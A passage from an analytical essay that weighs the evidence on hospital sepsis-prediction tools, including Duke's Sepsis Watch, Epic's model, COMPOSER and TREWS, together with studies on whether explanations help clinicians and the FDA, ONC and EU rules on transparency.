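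Researchers can check for this by counting only the scores a model gives before doctors act. In 2024, Kamran and colleagues evaluated sepsis models on scores from before treatment began. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, applied a similar test to the most widely used product, Epic Systems' sepsis model. Epic, which also supplies Duke's electronic health record, released the first version in 2018 and a new one in 2022. Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems.

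The new model's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 when the deadline for its predictions was the time patients met the criteria for sepsis. When the researchers moved the deadline up to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the range fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The model's correct predictions typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the doctors, depending on the health system. A sepsis model can therefore detect something that doctors have not yet acted on. However, the test's definition of sepsis required both a culture and antibiotics, so it left out every case that doctors never treated.

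Bedoya et al. and Valan et al. both measured Sepsis Watch against the full sepsis criteria rather than the doctor's first order. Bedoya et al. report a median warning time of five hours, but a doctor may already have been worried for some of that time. The Epic result is only partly reassuring because Epic's model and Sepsis Watch use different inputs.

Epic's first model used antibiotics as an input, and it performed poorly when researchers scored it against the time when clinicians first suspected sepsis. It was a logistic regression, which a person could in principle read, but Epic kept it proprietary while hundreds of hospitals used it. Several outside teams found its accuracy poor. This supports the Duke team's view that testing protects patients and that a simple model is not automatically safe. But anyone who had seen antibiotics on the list of inputs could have objected before any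 hospital used the model.

Wong and colleagues also found that the score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 between health systems, even though each had tuned the model to its own patients. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Given this variation, the Duke team's insistence on local testing looks well justified.

### What happened to patients at Duke

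A tool's accuracy does not show whether it helps patients. Valan and colleagues note that some systems have predicted sepsis without changing care or outcomes. But in a small randomised study at one centre, patients treated with the help of Epic's model spent more days alive and out of hospital, although the model's first version performed poorly elsewhere.

The registered trial of Sepsis Watch was meant to measure compliance with the treatment bundle as its main outcome, with secondary outcomes including deaths in hospital, use of intensive care and length of stay. Sendak and colleagues published baseline figures for 1,377 patients who developed sepsis in Duke's emergency department between March and August 2018. Of these, 50.9% received antibiotics, a lactate test and a blood culture within three hours, and 8.9% died in hospital. Antibiotics were the step least often completed on time,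 at 62% of patients.

Better compliance would not by itself prove that patients did better. Sendak and colleagues acknowledge that very early antibiotics may not improve outcomes, and they planned to watch for overtreatment.

BiotechHunter's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists 32,003 participants and a completion date of July 5, 2019. Duke had already extended the tool to two community hospitals that June. The trial's results do not appear to have been published. In January 2024, a rival team at the University of California San Diego wrote that nobody had reported patient outcomes for Sepsis Watch. Two months later, the Duke team wrote in a preprint on the Ohio hospitals that the tool still needed prospective testing to measure its impact.

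Even so, the Duke Institute for Health Innovation claimed in its *2018 Impact Report* that since the launch, the hospital had doubled the three-hour SEP-1 compliance it reports each quarter to the federal government. This probably refers to the official measure, which hospitals calculate by checking a random sample of charts by hand, and on which Duke had been doing poorly. It cannot refer to the trial's baseline of 50.9%, because doubling that would give more than 100%. The institute gives neither the old figure nor the new one, so compliance could have risen from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%.

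*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) repeats the claim that compliance doubled and cites the Duke team's 2020 implementation study for it. That study does not contain this result, and the Duke team states in it that they present no data on clinical impact.

The missing results matter for the FAT* paper's argument because the paper offered the registered trial as a way to hold the designers accountable. Duke's managers received weekly compliance figures and may have had good reason to keep the system running, but people outside Duke, including patients, have no published trial results to judge it by.

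### COMPOSER and TREWS

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports the San Diego team's results with COMPOSER, a deep learning model that alerts nurses in two emergency departments. The team compared 5,065 septic patients from before the launch with 1,152 from the five months after it. After the launch, 9.5% of septic patients died in hospital, 1.9 percentage points fewer than the team expected without the alerts. Bundle compliance was 5 percentage points higher than expected.

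The reported drop in deaths is measured against a statistical forecast that mortality would otherwise have risen to 11.4%. Compared with the 10.3% mortality before the launch, the drop is only about 0.8 points. A rise was plausible, since the five months ran from December to April and septic patients do worse in winter, but the size of the reported drop depends heavily on the forecast's accuracy. The drop was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals, the one that mainly serves poorer patients.

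COMPOSER has two features for handling doubtful scores that Sepsis Watch lacks. When a patient's data differ too much from the training data, perhaps because of a typing error, the model labels the case indeterminate instead of scoring it. Each alert also lists the main factors behind the score. The indeterminate label doesn't explain a score, but it addresses one of the best reasons for wanting an explanation, which is that a particular score may be unreliable.

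TREWS, another machine learning system, also lists reasons with its alerts. Scientific American reported that clinicians used it in more than 760,000 encounters, including more than 17,000 with patients who developed sepsis, and that the results suggested earlier diagnosis and fewer deaths. Boussina and colleagues note that the benefit appeared when a clinician confirmed the alert and that the study was not randomised. Clinicians may have confirmed alerts more readily for patients whose sepsis was easier to recognise and treat, which would make the system look more effective than it was.

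The published results don't establish that giving reasons for an alert saves lives. Duke, whose system gives no reasons, has not published its outcome results, but that doesn't mean they were negative. The three systems also differ in their models, hospitals and staff. In San Diego, every nurse who received an alert also received the reasons for it. Only a comparison of the same alert with and without reasons could show whether they made any difference.

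## Whether explanations help clinicians, and what regulators require

In a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested what explanations add to a model's advice by showing some clinicians the advice with an explanation and others the same advice without one. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states. The clinicians read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

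Each clinician saw nine cases, according to The Hospitalist: two without AI, six with a model's predictions, and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models, including one that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. A group of 226 clinicians also saw an explanation, a heat map of the chest X-ray marking the areas that influenced the model's prediction. The other 231 saw only the predictions.

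Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* and The Hospitalist report how far accuracy moved from there, in percentage points:

| Model | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Clinicians followed the biased models' bad advice, mostly by accepting diagnoses the patient did not have, even though the heat maps should have exposed the bias. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team made the maps obvious by having them highlight only parts of the X-ray unrelated to the illness. For the model biased by age, the map highlighted low bone density.

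Replacing the biased model with the standard one made a difference of about 14 points, while adding an explanation to either made a difference of about 2. This is good evidence for the Duke team's decision to put its effort into testing. It is weaker evidence against explanations in general, because a heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a model but leaves the clinician to guess why. The Duke physicians who asked why a patient had been flagged wanted something more like a list of symptoms and results. Explanations may also be more useful to researchers with time to examine a whole model, like those who spotted the asthma rule, than to a doctor deciding one case.

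### Advice on treating sepsis

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) tested explanations of AI recommendations for treating sepsis. Their model, the AI Clinician, recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. It uses patients' measurements to sort them into 750 states. For each state, it recommends whichever of 25 dose combinations it estimates will save the most lives.

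The researchers asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud as they chose treatments for four real patients from a hospital database. The clinicians had no AI for the first patient and an AI recommendation without an explanation for the second. For the third, the recommendation came with a SHAP chart of the five measurements that most influenced which state the AI assigned to the patient. For the fourth, it came with a chart comparing five possible treatments.

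Clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when they saw the SHAP chart than when they saw only its recommendation, and they rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. But they chose the AI's treatment about 42% of the time with either display, compared with 33% when they could not see the recommendation.

Each percentage is based on only 24 decisions. Everyone saw the displays in the same order, so some of the rise in confidence could have come from getting used to the tool. Nobody knows which treatments were right, so more agreement with the AI might have been good or bad for the patients.

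The recordings are more informative than the percentages. One doctor had assumed the advice depended on the pressure in a central vein, but found blood urea on the chart instead. Another could not see why low urea would call for fluids rather than vasopressors, and rejected the recommendation. Without an explanation, neither doctor would have had anything so specific to question. Several participants said their trust would depend above all on rigorous evidence that the AI improved outcomes, which is close to London's view.

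The study also weakens one of the Duke team's reasons for doing without explanations, that every septic patient gets the same treatment. Sivaraman and colleagues write that intensive care clinicians treat sepsis in widely varying ways and that guidelines allow this. The Duke argument therefore works for an alert that starts the first steps of the bundle, but not for a model that advises on later doses.

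They also suggest why clinicians accepted Sepsis Watch and TREWS. Developers could check both systems against known outcomes, and the systems helped coordinate care without replacing anyone's judgment. Clinicians who did not trust the alerts could also ignore them. If that is partly why they accepted Sepsis Watch, their acceptance is weaker evidence of trust than it seems.

### Newer studies

Later research has mostly found the same. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone and 87.7% with an AI prediction. Adding a map of the image regions that mattered to the prediction raised their accuracy to 88.5%, but this further improvement was not statistically significant. The reviewers rated only eight of the studies they examined, or 15.7%,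 as having a low risk of bias.

*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a 2025 review, found that the AI's correctness and clinicians' prior views of AI had more consistent effects than explainability did.

The best evidence for explanations comes from a study that mixed correct and incorrect advice. Clinicians who saw explanations did better overall at accepting the correct advice and rejecting the incorrect advice, according to *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review. The review also found over-reliance or similar biases in three of the eleven studies that examined whether clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. These biases appeared particularly when the explanations were very reassuring or the clinicians were short of time.

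*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a positive result from an experiment in which all the advice was correct, and acknowledges this limitation. The result is weaker evidence that explanations help, because an explanation that only made people more likely to follow the advice would have raised accuracy just as well.

### Validation first

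Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam had warned about this in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021. They argued that current explanation methods can help developers study a model's general behaviour but cannot justify a decision about one patient. A highlighted area on an X-ray shows which region mattered to the model but not what the model found there, so the clinician guesses, probably in the model's favour. The three writers recommended thorough validation inside and outside the hospital where a model was developed, and cautioned against requiring explanations.

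*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, describes post-hoc explanations as unstable and says they often do not reflect the model's logic. *To explain or not to explain?*, from 2022, warns that clinicians may mistake a correlation for a cause. For example, if Sepsis Watch listed antibiotics as the main reason for a high score, a nurse might take this as a sign of how ill the patient was, when it mostly meant that a doctor already suspected an infection.

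Defenders of explanation reply that critics set the standard too high. *AI agents in Alzheimer's disease management*, a 2026 review, argues that clinicians need the kind of reasons a colleague would give, consistent with accepted medical thinking, rather than an account of every computational step. It adds that newer models can write such reasons in prose. It also cites work suggesting that an opaque model can be acceptable for low-risk screening if it is accurate, but that a high-risk intervention needs a full justification.

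The comparison with a colleague is fair, but it does not address the Michigan result, because a well-written reason may be just as unfaithful to the model as a heat map, and more persuasive. The point about stakes is more useful. A red card at Duke leads to a phone call, not directly to treatment, so Sepsis Watch is closer to screening. The stakes are higher if staff come to rely on the tool and pay less attention to patients it has not flagged.

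### From written cases to a ward

The experiments took place in quiet conditions, the Michigan study as a web survey and the sepsis study over video calls. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a 2026 experiment with physicians, acknowledges that real clinicians draw on several sources of information and usually have more than two options. Eleven of the 24 clinicians in the sepsis study said they would want to gather more information at the bedside, for instance with an ultrasound scan. A doctor on a ward can check doubtful advice in ways the participants could not, but may also have other patients waiting and be more inclined to accept the advice unchecked.

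Participants in these studies also had little chance to learn how far to trust a model, whereas Duke's nurses had months. These experiments cannot show whether a list of reasons would have made the nurses' phone calls to physicians shorter or more convincing. But the Michigan study does show that a hospital should not count on explanations to protect patients from a bad model.

### The FDA's test

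US law does not require medical software to explain itself. It does treat some software more leniently if clinicians can check the reasons for its advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support software from that category if it meets four criteria. As the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets them, the software must:

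1. not analyse medical images, signals, or patterns of repeated readings from a monitoring system;
2. work with medical information, such as a patient's test results or clinical guidelines;
3. give a health professional recommendations, without replacing or directing that person's judgment;
4. let the professional "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so as not to rely primarily on them.

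The fourth criterion covers both kinds of transparency, about the whole model and about its output for a particular patient. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of how developers built and validated the algorithm. It also recommends information about the patient, including any missing or unexpected data, and notes that seeing how the logic applied to that patient helps clinicians.

The FDA's 2022 guidance also treated time-critical software as failing the third criterion, as JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* explains. Since revising the guidance in January 2026, the agency considers urgency under the fourth criterion instead. It reasons that a clinician in a hurry has no time to review the basis for a recommendation and is more likely to over-rely on it.

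The revision also relaxed the rules for software that gives a single output, such as one risk score. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software if only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

Sepsis alerts gain little from this. One of the FDA's examples of a device is software that detects a life-threatening condition, "such as stroke or sepsis", and alerts a clinician. Another is software that analyses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings from a patient's record to warn of deterioration. At a public session in March, recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials said that alerts are not automatically devices and that predicting harm within 24 hours does not always make software time-critical. But they repeated the sepsis example unchanged.

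### Where this leaves Sepsis Watch

Sendak and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they had "worked closely with regulatory officials" so that Sepsis Watch would qualify as decision support rather than a diagnostic device. They had some grounds for this. Physicians reviewed each patient themselves before deciding on treatment, so it would be hard to argue that the team meant them to rely primarily on the score.

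But those doctors were reviewing the patient, and the legal test is whether they can review the basis for the recommendation, which a red card does not show. In a comparable example, the FDA classes software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram as a device, even though the task is not urgent, partly because clinicians cannot see "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". Duke discloses much more about its model's inputs and testing than the maker in that example does, but a nurse looking at a red card cannot see the key variables either.

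An unexplained sepsis score therefore fits the current test badly, because it is urgent and its basis is hidden. This does not settle the status of Sepsis Watch, since the guidance is not binding, developers may meet the criteria in other ways, and Duke launched the tool before either version of the guidance existed.

Adding explanations would probably not change whether the software counts as a device. The FDA's sepsis example makes no exception for alerts that come with reasons, so it seems to cover TREWS as well, and even Duke's rule-based black cards. Being a device means that the FDA oversees the software's safety and effectiveness, not that the software is banned.

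This makes the FAT* paper's comparison with laboratory tests look awkward. It relied on regulators vouching for the tests, but the team worked to keep Sepsis Watch out of the category in which a regulator would have vouched for its model.

### Labels for whole models

Another federal rule, HTI-1, deals only with documentation. ONC, the office that certifies electronic health record systems, finalised it in late 2023. It requires developers of certified systems to disclose 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). The attributes include the tool's output, its intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of its training and test data, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). Users must be able to open a plain-language version of the attributes from within the software. Developers had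 until the end of 2024 to comply.

This is much like Duke's Model Facts sheet, and it also gives no reasons for an individual patient's score. The duty applies to tools supplied as part of certified health IT, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains. So it should cover the sepsis model Epic sells with its record system, but probably not a tool a hospital builds itself and runs alongside Epic's system, as Duke did.

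The rule may not last, because a proposal called HTI-5 would "fully remove" the requirement, in the words of ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The proposal had not been finalized in August 2026, so the disclosure requirement remained in force. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. In a February letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the disclosures to a nutrition label.

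ONC's point about utility is reasonable, since the designers of Duke's label warned that it still needed rigorous testing. But a hospital committee choosing a sepsis model would want to know what data its developers had trained it on, even if busy clinicians never opened the label.

### The European rules

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output, and to supply instructions covering purpose, accuracy and known limitations. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to over-reliance, and override or ignore their output. A tool like Sepsis Watch could meet much of both requirements with a good label and a workflow that leaves the decision to the physician, although it is debatable how much a user must understand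 to "interpret" a score.

Article 86 gives a right to explanation to people significantly affected by a decision, not to clinicians. An affected person can ask what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. A hospital could answer that without tracing a neural network's calculation. The right covers only the uses listed in one annex to the Act, which include emergency patient triage but not medical devices in general. A septic patient's claim could therefore depend on whether the warning system counts as triage.

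An amendment that took effect in July 2026 gave hospitals and developers more time to work this out. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for the uses listed in that annex, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

### The Duke team's later position

In their implementation study six months after the FAT* paper, Sendak, Elish and their colleagues again called interpretability a low priority, for the same reason. But they also wrote that Duke's clinical leaders "were willing to trade-off model interpretability for performance gains".

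This position is more modest than the claim that model outputs do not need to be explainable. It treats interpretability as something valuable that Duke gave up for accuracy. It also makes the decision easier to check, because researchers can measure the gain in accuracy, as the team did by comparing the full model with Cox regression.
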